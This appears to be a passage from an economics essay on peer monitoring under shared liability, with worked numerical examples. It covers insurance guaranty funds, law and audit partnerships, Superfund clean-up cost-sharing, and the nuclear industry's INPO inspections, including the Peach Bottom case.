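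But law firms compete for clients and must keep their secrets, so one firm can hardly inspect another's files. ALAS employs its own lawyers to advise members on avoiding claims, and each firm makes a partner responsible for loss prevention. An adviser who serves all the firms can learn from a mistake at one and warn the rest without identifying the firm. Since a mutual can also turn away firms it considers risky, a low rate of claims would not show how much this advice helped.

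### Paying for insurers that fail

Insurance guaranty associations make insurers pay for the failures of rivals they did not choose. When an American insurer fails, the association in each affected state pays its policyholders' claims, usually up to a limit, and charges the surviving insurers. Bohn and Hall explain in *The Moral Hazard of Insuring the Insurers* that these associations collect the money only after a failure, unlike the federal fund for bank deposits. The charge generally depends on how much premium an insurer collects in the state, not on how much risk it takes. States usually cap the yearly charge, and many let insurers recover it through tax credits or higher prices.

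Charging insurers after another insurer fails may give each of them only a weak reason to watch for trouble, because preventing a failure saves each insurer only its own share of the charge. Suppose a failure would leave $50 million of claims unpaid. An insurer with 2 per cent of the market would owe $1 million, so cutting the chance of the failure by five percentage points would save it $50,000 on average. If tax credits later returned 80 per cent of the charge, the saving would fall to $10,000.

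Even the full $50,000 gives an insurer no reason to investigate a rival if it cannot act on what it finds. An insurer cannot demand a reckless competitor's accounts, raise its contribution or expel it from the association. It can complain to the state regulator, but the other insurers would free-ride on its evidence. The guaranty fund's charges also do little to deter the reckless insurer, because the surviving insurers pay them if it fails.

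A guarantee also gives policyholders less reason to avoid a risky insurer. In the earlier example, they lost $25 million on average when the insurer gambled. If a guaranty association covers their claims in full, they receive $90 million either way, and the other insurers bear that loss. The NBER's *State Guaranty Funds Encourage Insurers to Take Excessive Risks* points out that insurers close to insolvency are the most tempted to gamble, since their owners have almost nothing left to lose.

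States enacted guaranty fund laws for property and liability insurers between 1969 and 1982. *Guaranty Funds and Risktaking* (Mayers, Lee and Smith, 1997) found that insurers' asset portfolios became riskier after the laws took effect, but the increase was significant only among stock insurers. Because the states acted in different years, a single nationwide change in investment markets is a less likely explanation.

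The guarantee should have given mutuals a reason to gamble too. With their claims guaranteed, the members of the mutual in the example would expect $115 million with the gamble and $100 million without it. But a mutual's managers own no shares that would rise in value if the gamble paid off. Ownership is also scattered among thousands of policyholders, which makes them poor monitors but may also have kept them from organising to press managers to exploit the guarantee.

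## Partnerships and the end of unlimited partner liability

Partners in a law or accounting firm can watch one another far more easily than the thousands of policyholders who own a mutual insurer can. They work together and share the profits, and until the 1990s they were usually liable for one another's mistakes with all their personal assets. When many firms gained the right to limit that liability, researchers could test whether partners became less careful.

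### Sharing what a team produces

When two people lift a crate together, no one can tell from the result how hard each of them worked. Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz argued in 1972 that such a team needs a monitor who can dismiss slackers. To give the monitor a reason to be diligent, they proposed that the monitor keep whatever is left after paying everyone else. This arrangement, an ordinary firm with one owner and hired workers, suits manual work better than legal work, because a supervisor learns little by watching a lawyer think. Alchian and Demsetz therefore expected professionals to share profits in small firms.

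Sharing profits weakens each partner's reason to work. Holmstrom (1981), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, analysed a team whose members can observe only their total output. Border (2004), in *Moral hazard in teams*, lays out this setting formally. A partner will make the right effort only if they keep every extra dollar it brings in. But the partners' shares must add up to the firm's revenue, so they cannot all keep the full amount that their effort adds.

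Suppose a partner's effort *e* brings in $100,000 × *e* and costs that partner the equivalent of $50,000 × *e*². Revenue minus cost is highest at an effort of 1. But in a firm of *N* partners with equal shares, each receives only 1/*N* of what they bring in and so chooses an effort of 1/*N*.

| Partners | Partner's share of an extra dollar | Effort | Net gain per partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 | 1 | $50,000 |
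| 5 | 20 cents | 0.2 | $18,000 |
| 500 | 0.2 cents | 0.002 | $200 |

Holmstrom's remedy was to give the firm's revenue to someone else when it falls short of a target. Five partners could agree that an outsider gets everything unless they bring in the full $500,000. Anyone who slacked would lose their own $100,000 share. But the outsider could pay one partner $60,000 to do nothing. Counting the effort saved, that partner would be $10,000 better off than by working, and the outsider would collect the $400,000 brought in by the other four.

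Rasmusen (1987) showed in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams* that Holmstrom's remedy does not always work when partners dislike risk. Such partners may be able to do without the outsider by adopting what Rasmusen called a "massacre" contract, which punishes all but one of them when revenue is low. Suppose the five partners draw lots and the winner takes everything. A partner who did no work would have a one in five chance of $400,000, worth $80,000 on average. That is more than the $50,000 from working, so the contract deters only partners who strongly dislike risk.

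Most partnerships rely on gentler pressure. Eugene Kandel and Edward Lazear argued in 1992 that partners work harder than their profit shares alone would justify because slacking brings guilt or their colleagues' disapproval. If disapproval in the example makes doing nothing feel $40,000 worse than making the full effort, with a proportionally smaller penalty for smaller shortfalls, effort in the firm of five rises from 0.2 to 0.6.

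Somebody has to apply this pressure, however. If confronting a colleague raises that colleague's effort by 0.4, the firm earns an extra $40,000. The partner who spoke up receives $8,000 of it in a firm of five but only $80 in a firm of 500. If the confrontation costs that partner the equivalent of $1,000 in time and ill feeling, it is worthwhile for that partner only in a firm with fewer than 40 partners. Partners in a large firm also see less of one another's work, which weakens shame. Guilt does not depend on being seen, so Kandel and Lazear thought firms could gain by building loyalty among their members.

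### Homes and savings at stake

Unlimited liability gave partners a further reason to watch one another, because a colleague's mistake could cost them more than their share of the profits. According to an article from the Hong Kong accountants' institute, HKICPA, a successful claim against a traditional partnership is paid first from insurance, then from the firm's assets, and then from the partners' personal assets, even if only one partner was at fault. Unlike Lloyd's Names, partners were jointly and severally liable.

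Lennox and Li (2012), in *The consequences of protecting audit partners' personal assets*, give the example of a firm with assets of $50 million that faces a $150 million claim. The partners lose the $50 million and must pay the other $100 million from their personal assets. If there are 500 equal partners who can all pay, each loses $300,000. A partner who reviewed a colleague's work and cut the chance of the claim by one percentage point would save $3,000 on average, enough to justify a review that took $2,000 of the partner's time. The same reduction would save all the partners together $1.5 million, so they would gain even more by jointly paying for training and a department to check one another's work.

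Unlimited liability might also reassure clients. A firm that could limit its partners' liability but chose not to would signal confidence in their work. Clients might then pay more, which would compensate the partners for the risk.

Carr and Mathewson (1988), in *Unlimited Liability as a Barrier to Entry*, took a much less favourable view, arguing that unlimited liability raises the cost of capital and keeps firms inefficiently small. They also argued that governments can, under some conditions, protect the profits of favoured firms by imposing it selectively. They tested the theory on Scottish banks and American law firms. The law-firm test compared corporations with partnerships and sole proprietorships, but lawyers in many states could choose among these forms. *Unlimited Liability and Law Firm Organization* (1991), a comment on that test, raised questions about the effect of taxes and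 the direction of causation. If large firms were more likely to incorporate, for instance, a difference in size would not show that limited liability had made them grow.

### The limited liability partnership

After the savings and loan failures of the 1980s, government agencies sued law and accounting firms that had worked for the failed institutions. Partners risked losing their personal assets over work they had no part in. Largely in response, Texas passed the first law allowing limited liability partnerships (LLPs) in 1991, as Open Textbooks' *Background* (2016) explains. Every other state later followed.

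Egan (2000), in *Choice Of Business Entity*, describes an LLP as a general partnership whose partners have substantially less personal liability. The original Texas law protected partners only from claims over their colleagues' negligence and other misconduct. They remained liable for their own mistakes and could still lose whatever they had invested in the firm. They were also liable for the firm's ordinary debts, such as rent, until Texas widened the protection in 1997.

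Suppose that one partner in the example of the $150 million claim was negligent and has $2 million outside the firm. Conversion to an LLP greatly increases what this partner loses, because the other partners no longer help pay the claim. A limited company, by contrast, protects even the negligent partner's outside wealth.

| | Unlimited partnership | LLP | Limited company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss to each innocent partner | $300,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
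| Loss to the negligent partner | $300,000 | $2.1 million | $100,000 |
| Left unpaid to the claimant | Nothing | $98 million | $100 million |

In an LLP, a review that cuts the chance of a colleague's mistake by one percentage point saves the reviewer only $1,000, so it is no longer worth $2,000 of a partner's time. But partners who cut the chance of their own mistakes by the same amount now save $21,000 instead of $3,000. Because partners have less reason to monitor one another but more reason to be careful themselves, Lennox and Li concluded that theory cannot predict whether an LLP's work will be better or worse overall.

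Romley, Talley and Savych (2007) report in *Do the Owners of Small Law Firms Benefit from Limited Liability?* that some observers expected limited liability to help small law firms most. Among British audit firms, however, Lennox and Li found that larger ones were more likely to convert. Unlimited liability was most frightening in large firms, where mutual monitoring was least practical. A partner in a firm of 100 has 99 colleagues to worry about and cannot follow all their work.

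Many New York law firms also converted, but a significant number remained general partnerships, according to *The Economics of Limited Liability*. It found that theories based on unlimited liability could not adequately explain firms' choices, which also depended on what their rivals for clients and prestige were doing. A firm may therefore keep unlimited liability for reasons other than signaling its quality.

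### Whether auditors became less careful

A careless audit of a company's accounts can mislead investors who never hired the auditor. Muzatko, Johnstone and colleagues (2004), in *An Empirical Investigation of IPO Underpricing*, tested whether audit firms' conversion to LLPs affected the prices of newly listed shares. If a company sells shares at $10 and they immediately trade at $11.50, it has underpriced them by 15 per cent. Investors who trust the audit less, or expect to recover less from the auditor in court, might demand a larger discount.

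The study compared American share offerings in 1993 and 1994. Every audit firm in the sample became an LLP in 1994, so there were no unconverted firms for comparison. Lennox and Li point out that this makes it impossible to separate the effect of conversion from other changes between the two years. Later American data are no easier to interpret, because Congress reduced audit firms' own exposure to lawsuits in 1995.

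Britain allowed LLPs from 2001, and firms there converted at different times or not at all. Lennox and Li followed 95 audit firms from 1999 to 2008, of which 38 became LLPs and 57 kept unlimited liability. They compared changes in each firm's work after it converted with changes at firms that had not converted.

Across 392,987 audits, the converted firms were no less willing to qualify their approval of a client's accounts or warn of problems. In a smaller sample of 60,968 audits, their clients' profits showed no more sign of manipulation through accounting adjustments. The firms did not lose market share or have to cut fees, and the share prices of their listed clients did not react significantly to the conversions.

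These results weaken the case for requiring auditors to accept unlimited liability, but they do not show that partners monitored one another as much as before. If monitoring declined while partners took more care over their own audits, the two effects could have cancelled out. Audit opinions and accounting adjustments are also indirect measures of quality, and might not reflect the rare, disastrous failures that are most likely to bring claims larger than the firm's assets.

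Partners also still had a lot to lose inside their firms. At 21 converting firms that disclosed the figures, the average partner's stake was typically between £100,000 and £400,000. Lennox and Li found no sign that firms paid this money out after converting. Damage to a firm's reputation could also cost partners future income.

The British firms' replies to a short questionnaire offer little support for the idea that unlimited liability serves as a signal. Of the 11 unconverted firms that answered, eight said they wanted to keep their accounts private, since an LLP has to publish them. Five did not want another audit firm to inspect their books. They had reason to worry, because converted firms began losing, on average, about half a client more each year to the firms that audited them.

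The mix of clients did change. Before conversion, publicly traded companies, which expose auditors to more lawsuits, provided an average of 5.8 per cent of a converting firm's fees. Conversion raised this share by 2.7 percentage points. Firms may have become more willing to take risky work without doing it less carefully.

Firth and colleagues reached a different conclusion about China, that limited liability made auditors less cautious. They found that in audits from 2000 to 2004, partnerships with unlimited liability were more likely than limited companies to issue qualified or otherwise modified opinions.

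The studies covered different kinds of limited liability. A British LLP protected only partners who had not been negligent, whereas a Chinese limited company protected everyone. In the earlier example, a partner in a limited company saves only $1,000 by making their own work one percentage point safer, compared with $21,000 in an LLP. The Chinese companies' auditors therefore had less reason to monitor one another and to be careful themselves. Lennox and Li also suggest that limited liability may do less harm in countries such as Britain, where other institutions help maintain audit quality.

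### Andersen and the investment banks

Arthur Andersen, one of the largest American audit firms, became an LLP in 1994 and collapsed in 2002 over its work for the energy company Enron and its destruction of related documents. A loss of monitoring among partners after the conversion is a doubtful explanation, because the other major American audit firms converted in the same year and survived. Andersen's partners also still had a strong reason to monitor the Enron audit, since even those who had no part in it lost their firm.

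Many American investment banks were partnerships until they began to adopt limited liability in the 1970s, often by selling shares to the public. When Bear Stearns went public in 1985, an analyst said that partners were more prudent because "they are putting their own money where their mouths are".

*Limited Liability in Investment Banking and Firms' Access to Capital* (Diao, Golubov and Pandes, 2026) compares six investment banks that ended unlimited partner liability, including Bear Stearns and Goldman Sachs, with similar banks whose legal form did not change. After the switch, the companies that the six banks took public were 13 percentage points more likely to be young. Underpricing of these companies' shares rose by about 9.5 percentage points, compared with average underpricing of 17.4 per cent. The companies whose bonds the banks sold had credit ratings about one notch lower.

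Like the British auditors, the banks took on riskier clients, but Diao and colleagues found no evidence that the banks investigated those clients less carefully. They spent no less time preparing each offering, and their clients' shares were no more likely to perform badly in the long run. Banks that went public without changing their partners' liability did not show the same pattern, which suggests that limited liability mattered more than public ownership. However, like the savings institutions that switched to stock ownership, the banks may have planned to take more risk before they converted.

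## Superfund and the firms that share clean-up costs

In 1980 Congress passed the Comprehensive Environmental Response, Compensation, and Liability Act, known as Superfund, which made companies that had sent waste to the same dump share the cost of cleaning it up. Unlike partners in a law firm, who choose one another and know that they share liability, these companies had often never heard of each other. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can clean up a site and recover the cost from them, or make them do the work. *De Minimis Settlement Under Superfund* (Kornhauser and Revesz, 1992) reports that the EPA's priority list had about 1,200 sites by 1992, with an average clean-up cost of about $25 million.

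### Who has to pay

Four classes of party are liable under the U.S. Code: a site's present owners and operators, those who owned or operated it when the dumping took place, those who arranged for the disposal (mostly the businesses that produced the waste), and transporters who chose the site. The government does not have to show that any of them was careless, and they can be liable for waste dumped decades ago. A party can escape liability by proving that an act of God, a war or a third party was the sole cause. But a producer cannot blame the haulier it hired, because the third-party defence does not cover people the producer had a contract with.

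Congress deleted the words "joint and several" from the Superfund bill shortly before passing it. In *United States v. Chem-Dyne Corp* (1983), Judge Carl Rubin concluded that Congress had left courts to decide case by case whether liability was joint and several. The government had sued 24 companies over an Ohio site that held waste from 289 producers and transporters. Some of the waste had mixed, and the parties disagreed about which chemicals had reached the groundwater. Rubin ruled that if the harm was indivisible, each company was liable for all of it, and that a company wanting to pay only its own part had to prove the harm could be divided. The federal appeals courts adopted his approach.

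In *Burlington Northern*, a case about a pesticide distributor's site in Arvin, California, two railways proved that their share of the harm could be separated from the rest. The trial court multiplied the railways' share of the land (19 per cent) by the share of the distributor's years in business during which it leased that land (45 per cent) and by the share of the contamination that came from the chemicals that mattered there (two-thirds). This gave about 6 per cent, which the court raised to 9 per cent to allow for error. The Supreme Court accepted this apportionment in 2009 (the opinion is on FindLaw). The distributor was insolvent, so taxpayers bore most of the cost.

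The law firm Goodwin, in *Supreme Court Endorses Apportionment of Liability and Clarifies Arranger Liability* (2009), called the decision a "stark shift away from joint and several liability". The Department of Justice replied in a speech that the facts were unusual and the old rule still applied. Later cases have mostly supported the department's view. Hyatt (2013), writing for environmental lawyers, reported that lower courts had dampened companies' hopes of proving that harm was divisible.

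### Dividing the bill

Suppose a clean-up costs $20 million and five companies sent waste to the site. One, Ash, is insolvent, so its $4 million share of the cost becomes an "orphan share". EPA can collect the whole $20 million from Birch, the largest contributor, and Birch can then sue the others for contribution. The court may divide the cost using whatever fairness factors it finds appropriate. If it divides the cost by volume of waste and spreads the orphan share the same way, Birch recovers $10 million and bears the other $10 million.

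Suppose Cedar settles with the government for $3 million before any of this happens. Under the U.S. Code, the settlement protects Cedar from contribution claims and reduces what the other three firms owe by $3 million, to $17 million.

| Company | Share of waste | Cost if all could pay | Cost with Ash insolvent | Cost if Cedar also settles for $3 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 20% | $4 million | Nothing | Nothing |
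| Birch | 40% | $8 million | $10 million | $11.33 million |
| Cedar | 20% | $4 million | $5 million | $3 million |
| Maple | 15% | $3 million | $3.75 million | $4.25 million |
| Oak | 5% | $1 million | $1.25 million | $1.42 million |

Cedar's discount costs the other three firms $2 million. If the law instead subtracted Cedar's full share of $5 million, the government would lose that $2 million. The rule Congress chose puts pressure on firms to settle before the others do, and the government can offer the first a discount without losing money as long as a solvent firm remains. Firms that object to another firm's cheap settlement have had little chance of getting a court to review it, according to the article *No Way Out?*.

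EPA has not used this power as aggressively as it could. Kornhauser and Revesz found that EPA consistently made solvent firms pay for insolvent ones, but divided the cost among the solvent firms by volume of waste. They think EPA held back partly because Congress was uneasy about joint and several liability and might have curtailed it.

### Bargaining as a group

EPA typically pursues a few large contributors and leaves them to find the other contributors. When it thinks negotiation would help, it must tell the parties who the others are and rank them by the volume of waste they sent, as far as it knows. The parties then have 60 days to make an offer, and EPA must normally wait 120 days before starting the clean-up or ordering them to do it.

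This gives strangers, many of them competitors, a reason to organise quickly. At a large site they usually form a group, choose a steering committee and share the cost of lawyers and engineers. They agree on a formula, often provisional, for dividing the bill, and the committee bargains with EPA for all of them. By the end of 1990, such parties had financed and supervised about 45 per cent of clean-ups. Kornhauser and Revesz give two reasons why companies might want to do the work themselves. The companies may control contractors' costs better than EPA would, and they may persuade EPA to accept a less extensive clean-up. The second reason puts the group's interest at odds with the agency's, much as a side contract among borrowers puts their interest at odds with the lender's, though the companies bargain openly.

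Small contributors, such as dry cleaners, hospitals and even pizza parlours, fit badly into these groups. Some owe only a few thousand dollars. As in Olson's theory, the large members may end up paying for the small ones, here because pursuing the small ones can cost more than they owe. If 200 small firms owe $5,000 each and it costs $6,000 to pursue each of them, the large firms are better off absorbing the $1 million.

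In 1986 Congress told EPA to offer early *de minimis* settlements to firms that had sent little waste to a site. A firm that sent 1 per cent of the waste to the $20 million site might pay $200,000 plus a premium of $100,000, and face no further claims over the site. If the clean-up costs $35 million, the firm's share would have been $350,000, and the large firms have to cover the missing $50,000. In exchange, they get $300,000 from the small firm without having to sue.

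The settlements came too late to save the small firms much money. Kornhauser and Revesz estimated that by June 1992 EPA had used them at only 52 of 253 suitable sites. On average, they came 81 months after EPA had put the site on its priority list. If legal costs accrue evenly, the small firms had by then spent about 80 per cent of what they would have spent had they waited for the clean-up to finish. At more than half of the 45 sites for which Kornhauser and Revesz had documents, EPA settled with the small firms no sooner than with the large ones. In June 1992, EPA told its regional offices to settle earlier by estimating costs from similar sites. Its policy is also not to pursue the very smallest contributors, because, it says, finding out what they owe and collecting it usually costs more than they would pay.

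### What the arguing cost

*Superfund and Transaction Costs* (Acton, Dixon and colleagues, 1992), a RAND Corporation study of insurers and very large industrial firms, measured how much they spent on deciding who should pay rather than on cleaning up. These transaction costs averaged 5 per cent of an industrial firm's spending at sites where it had spent more than $3 million, and 38 per cent at sites where it had spent between $100,000 and $500,000.

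In a second study, *Private-Sector Cleanup Expenditures and Transaction Costs at 18 Superfund Sites*, Dixon, Drezner and Hammitt (1993) followed 108 somewhat smaller firms at 18 sites from 1981 to 1991. They estimated that transaction costs made up 32 per cent of all private companies' spending at these sites, with a margin of error of 12 percentage points. Among the sampled firms with revenues below $100 million, the average was 60 per cent. A firm's size affected this percentage less than its share of the waste did, because part of the cost of defending itself does not depend on how much waste it sent.

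Insurers spent a far larger share of their money on disputes than the companies did. Dixon (1994), in *Fixing Superfund*, put insurers' transaction costs at 88 per cent of their outlays between 1986 and 1989. The private sector, counting both companies and insurers, had spent $11.3 billion by 1991, of which about 36 per cent, or roughly $4 billion, went on transaction costs.

These figures overstate the final share, because lawyers do much of their work before clean-up work begins. At the 18 sites, transaction costs made up 51 per cent of spending before the first detailed study but 20 per cent after clean-up work began. Dixon forecast a final share of 23 to 31 per cent. Some of this money paid for companies to investigate one another, as they searched for missing contributors and argued over who had sent what. Although this resembles peer monitoring, it came years after the waste was in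 the ground, so it could change who paid for the damage but not how much there was.

### Checking where the waste goes

Liability for past dumping cannot change how carefully companies dumped that waste. At most, it shows companies that a future Congress might impose retroactive liability again. But a company sending waste away today can still choose a better disposal site, and has reason to, because it may have to help clean up the site if it leaks.

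Suppose a badly run site is five percentage points more likely than a well-run one to need a $20 million clean-up. A producer that would bear 10 per cent of the cost saves $100,000 on average by avoiding the bad site, so a $10,000 inspection is well worth it. If half of the waste came from firms that later fail, the producer's share doubles to 20 per cent and its average saving to $200,000. A rich producer therefore has reason to ask who else uses a site, and to prefer one whose other customers could pay.

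A producer that would bear only 0.1 per cent of the clean-up cost saves $1,000, so it would not pay for a $10,000 inspection alone. Twenty such producers could split the fee at $500 each. But the clean-up may be decades away. At 5 per cent interest a year, $1,000 saved in 30 years is worth only about $230 today, and at least 44 producers would have to share the inspection for it to be worthwhile.

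Manufacturers set up CHWMEG to share inspections of waste facilities. It has more than 315 member organisations and has carried out over 6,300 reviews of more than 2,200 facilities in 56 countries, according to the waste association ISWA. European Business Magazine, which interviewed CHWMEG's marketing director, reports that this "shared-cost" model saves members money. Hired firms carry out the inspections. One of them, SC&A, did 175 reviews between 2003 and 2014. Its inspectors fill in a questionnaire, interview regulators, visit the site, check its records and write a risk assessment, as SBAIC's *Environmental, Health, Safety and Liability Review of Global Waste and Material Management Facilities* (2014) explains.

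CHWMEG avoids two problems that weakened other inspectors. Commercial waste companies cannot join, so its inspectors do not work for the businesses they inspect, whereas the managers of a shipowners' club work for the shipowners. CHWMEG can also limit its reports to members, which limits free-riding. A waste producer that has not paid does not learn which sites to avoid, though it still benefits if a facility makes repairs after an inspection.

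But these companies are inspecting a supplier they share, not monitoring one another. CHWMEG's numbers do not show how many facilities improved or how many members took their waste elsewhere. A producer that stops using a bad site protects itself, but less careful producers may keep using it.

Trying to improve someone else's conduct can also create liability. Shell sold pesticide to the distributor at Arvin and knew that its distributors often spilled it. It gave them safety manuals, offered discounts to those that improved their equipment and later required inspections by an engineer. The Arvin site was inspected twice but remained, in the trial court's word, "sloppy". The appeals court cited Shell's advice and supervision among its reasons for holding Shell liable. On that reasoning, a supplier might reduce its risk of liability by not monitoring its distributors at all. The Supreme Court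 reversed the ruling and treated the same efforts as evidence that Shell had not intended the spills. This removed a penalty for monitoring, but also meant that a seller could know about a customer's spills without having to pay for the clean-up.

### Whether the threat of liability prevents pollution

Sharing costs by volume can lead companies to dump too much, even if all of them can pay. Suppose that two firms each save $24,000 for every truckload they dump instead of treating. Cleaning up costs $1,000 times the square of the total number of truckloads, so each load makes the next one more expensive. Their joint gain would be highest, at $144,000, if they dumped 12 loads in total. But each firm pays only part of the extra cost that its own loads create, so if they decide separately, each dumps eight and their joint gain falls to $128,000. With ten firms deciding separately, it falls to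 about $48,000.

Each of the two firms would therefore like to restrain the other. If one cut its dumping from eight loads to six, the other would save $16,000. They could agree on six each, but either would then gain by secretly dumping more, so the agreement would need monitoring. The "domino" effect that Kornhauser and Revesz described makes the problem worse, since a firm facing a ruinous bill has no reason to limit its dumping.

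Volume is also a crude measure of harm. Rubin noted in the Chem-Dyne case that a chemical's toxicity has little to do with how much of it there is. In a later case, an appeals court let a trial judge give every gallon the same weight, even assuming that one company's waste was more toxic than another's (Environmental Law Reporter, 1999). A company that expects this has a reason to send less waste, but not to make its waste less dangerous.

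The clearest evidence that clean-up liability affects pollution concerns parent companies rather than peers. In 1998 the Supreme Court made it harder to hold some parents liable for their subsidiaries' clean-up costs. *The Limits of Limited Liability* (Pat Akey and Ian Appel, 2021) compares subsidiaries affected by the ruling with unaffected ones. Toxic emissions from the affected subsidiaries rose by 5 to 9 per cent, apparently because they invested less in pollution control, not because they produced more. This supports Shavell's argument for making parent companies liable too. A parent can order its subsidiary to install a filter, but unrelated companies that share a landfill usually have no such power over one another.

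## Nuclear operators and chemical firms: inspecting safety work when accidents are rare

Factories release toxic chemicals every year, so outsiders can measure whether a plant is getting cleaner. But reactor meltdowns and large chemical disasters are so rare that a careless firm may operate for decades without one. Peers who would suffer from such an accident cannot judge one another by their accident records, so they have to inspect one another's precautions.

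### What a clean record reveals

Suppose ten firms operate for twenty years, which makes 200 firm-years. If each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a catastrophe in any year, there is an 82 per cent chance that none of them has one. If they are twice as dangerous, the chance is still 67 per cent. An observer who began by thinking the two levels of risk equally likely would learn very little from a clean record:

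| Record without a catastrophe | Chance of it at a risk of 1 in 1,000 | Chance of it at a risk of 1 in 500 | Observer's new estimate that the risk is the lower one |
|---|---|---|---|
| One firm, 20 years | 98% | 96% | 50.5% |
| Ten firms, 20 years | 82% | 67% | 55% |
| Ten firms, 300 years | 5% | 0.2% | 95% |

Monitors can learn more from near misses than from catastrophes because near misses happen more often. If there are 100 near misses for every catastrophe, ten safer firms would average 20 near misses in twenty years and ten riskier ones would average 40. But firms usually report their own near misses, so a firm with a low count may just be hiding them. Monitors therefore also look at staffing, training, maintenance and procedures.

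When a firm's rating depends on visible effort, the firm has a reason to try to impress the inspector. A manager may update the manuals, which an inspector will read, instead of repairing a backup pump that nobody is likely to test. Staff may also behave well only while the inspector is there. Unannounced visits, like those of the clearinghouse examiners in Chicago, help with the second problem but not the first.

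### Inspectors from other power plants

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. That December, the American utilities that ran nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Rees drew on more than a hundred interviews to describe how INPO changed an industry in which each utility had behaved like an "island unto itself".

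The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill examined INPO in 2011 as a possible model for offshore drilling. It reported that a team of about 20 inspected each plant every two years. A third of the team were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities for that inspection only. They studied the plant's data for two weeks and then spent two weeks on site, where they watched operators handle simulated emergencies. INPO avoided checklists because it did not want plants to treat safety as box-ticking.

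Visiting engineers knew what to look for and took good ideas back to their own plants. They might also have gone easy on a plant whose staff could later inspect theirs, though INPO's permanent inspectors had less reason to. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has criticised some inspections as not rigorous enough and asked whether INPO can be impartial when the industry pays for it.

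INPO graded each site from 1 (best) to 5. Once a year, its president met privately with the chief executives of all 26 utilities and read out every grade. An executive whose plant received a 4 had to explain the grade at the meeting. Stoneturn Consultants' *From Three Mile Island to the Future* (2011), summarising Rees, calls this "management by embarrassment". Executives could also lend staff to a struggling plant.

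The public never saw the grades. INPO at first sent its inspection reports to the whole industry, but later gave each one only to the utility concerned, so that plant staff would speak more openly. In 1985, a group of senior utility executives recommended publicly naming the best and worst plants. According to Stoneturn Consultants, the industry accepted all of the group's recommendations except this one. Rees got INPO documents through the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government-owned utility that had to disclose its records.

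### Peach Bottom

Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant run by Philadelphia Electric, was a test of what INPO could do about a utility that ignored it. INPO's president, Zack Pate, recounted the case in a letter to Philadelphia Electric's directors in January 1988. Austin, the company's president, forwarded the letter to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator (Austin 1988).

In December 1984, INPO found that the plant's performance was declining, and a year later gave it a grade of 5. Pate warned the chief executive in letters and in person. In October 1986, INPO's inspectors saw some improvement and raised the grade to 4. Five months later, on 31 March 1987, the NRC ordered the plant to shut down because operators had been sleeping on duty. They had also played video games and sometimes left the control room area unattended, according to Stello (1988), in *Proposed Enforcement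 Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company*.

INPO had correctly identified low standards and weak supervision, but six engineers from General Electric, not INPO's visiting inspectors, reported the operators. The company had hired the engineers in late 1986 to work alongside the shifts and make the operators more professional. They complained to management without success and then went to the NRC. Pate's letter and Stello's paper both trace the shutdown order to reports of the operators' conduct, although the oil spill commission writes that INPO's concerns prompted it. The engineers were there every night and saw things that a team visiting for two weeks could easily miss.

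INPO had more influence over what happened next. It assembled a panel from other utilities to advise on the plant's recovery, and the panel objected that senior managers would not accept responsibility. When INPO's team presented further problems in October 1987, the chief executive asked, in effect, why they were raising these when the company had just reorganised. Pate then wrote to the directors, calling the operators' behaviour "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation", and asked the company to show the letter to its insurer, the plant's other owners and the NRC.

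Austin resigned on 3 February 1988, according to the campaign group TMIA (2019). The NRC (1988) fined the company more than it had ever fined a utility before. By March 1989, about half of the new managers had come from outside the company.

### Liability, reputation and the regulator

Shared liability was probably the weakest of the utilities' reasons to support INPO. Under the Price-Anderson Act, the owner of each reactor had to pay up to $5 million towards the damage from an accident at any other reactor. In *Preparing for the Improbable*, Dubin and Rothwell (1987) estimated that the Act required about $660 million of cover in total, including ordinary insurance.

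Cutting the yearly chance of disaster at someone else's reactor from 1 in 500 to 1 in 1,000 would therefore save an owner only $5,000 a year on average. Congress raised the contribution to $63 million in 1988, which would increase the saving to $63,000, but INPO was already eight years old by then. The Act also limited the industry's total liability, so others would bear part of the loss from a very large accident.

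The utilities' mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, gave them a more direct financial reason to cooperate. It covers damage to members' own plants and charges less for sites with good INPO grades. A utility that left INPO would have to arrange equivalent oversight and risk losing its insurance. The insurance was a separate reward of the kind Olson described, because a utility that wanted it had to help pay for the inspections.

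Utilities also stood to lose a great deal if the public turned against nuclear power. After Three Mile Island, they cancelled nearly 100 reactors they had planned or begun to build. Suppose another accident would close an owner's undamaged reactor for a year, at a cost of $200 million. Cutting the annual chance of that accident by 1 in 1,000 would save the owner an average of $200,000 a year, forty times the saving under the original liability rule. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, observes that a whole industry often bears the consequences when self-regulation fails. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, expects an "AI Three Mile Island" to damage all AI developers' reputations.

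Reputation gave the other utilities a reason to press Philadelphia Electric, but the power to close its plant lay with the NRC. INPO met the NRC four times a year and told it about serious problems at particular plants, so a utility that ignored INPO risked trouble with the regulator. Rees called the NRC the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". By 2011, an INPO rating of 5 was enough to trigger a shutdown, but Peach Bottom had earlier kept running after receiving one. Its managers ignored more than two years of warnings from their peers, which suggests that embarrassment alone was a weak sanction against a company that did not accept the criticism.

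### Whether the plants became safer

The industry's safety indicators improved. James Ellis, INPO's chief executive, testified in 2010 that the typical plant had gone from seven automatic emergency shutdowns a year in the early 1980s to none. Workers' collective radiation exposure had fallen to about a sixth of its earlier level. Plants also produced 91 per cent of the electricity they could have generated at full power, up from 63 per cent.

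The improvement cannot be credited to INPO alone. Every American nuclear utility belonged to it, so there were no non-members for comparison, and federal regulation also became stricter after Three Mile Island. Utilities also had their own financial reason to avoid shutdowns, since a reactor earns nothing while it is off.

About half of the country's reactors also passed from utilities with regulated prices to independent power companies, which some policymakers feared would neglect safety. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared changes at these reactors with changes at the others and found that safety improved after the sales. The finding casts doubt on the idea that peer inspection works only where regulation shields firms from competition, although the new owners still answered to INPO and the NRC.

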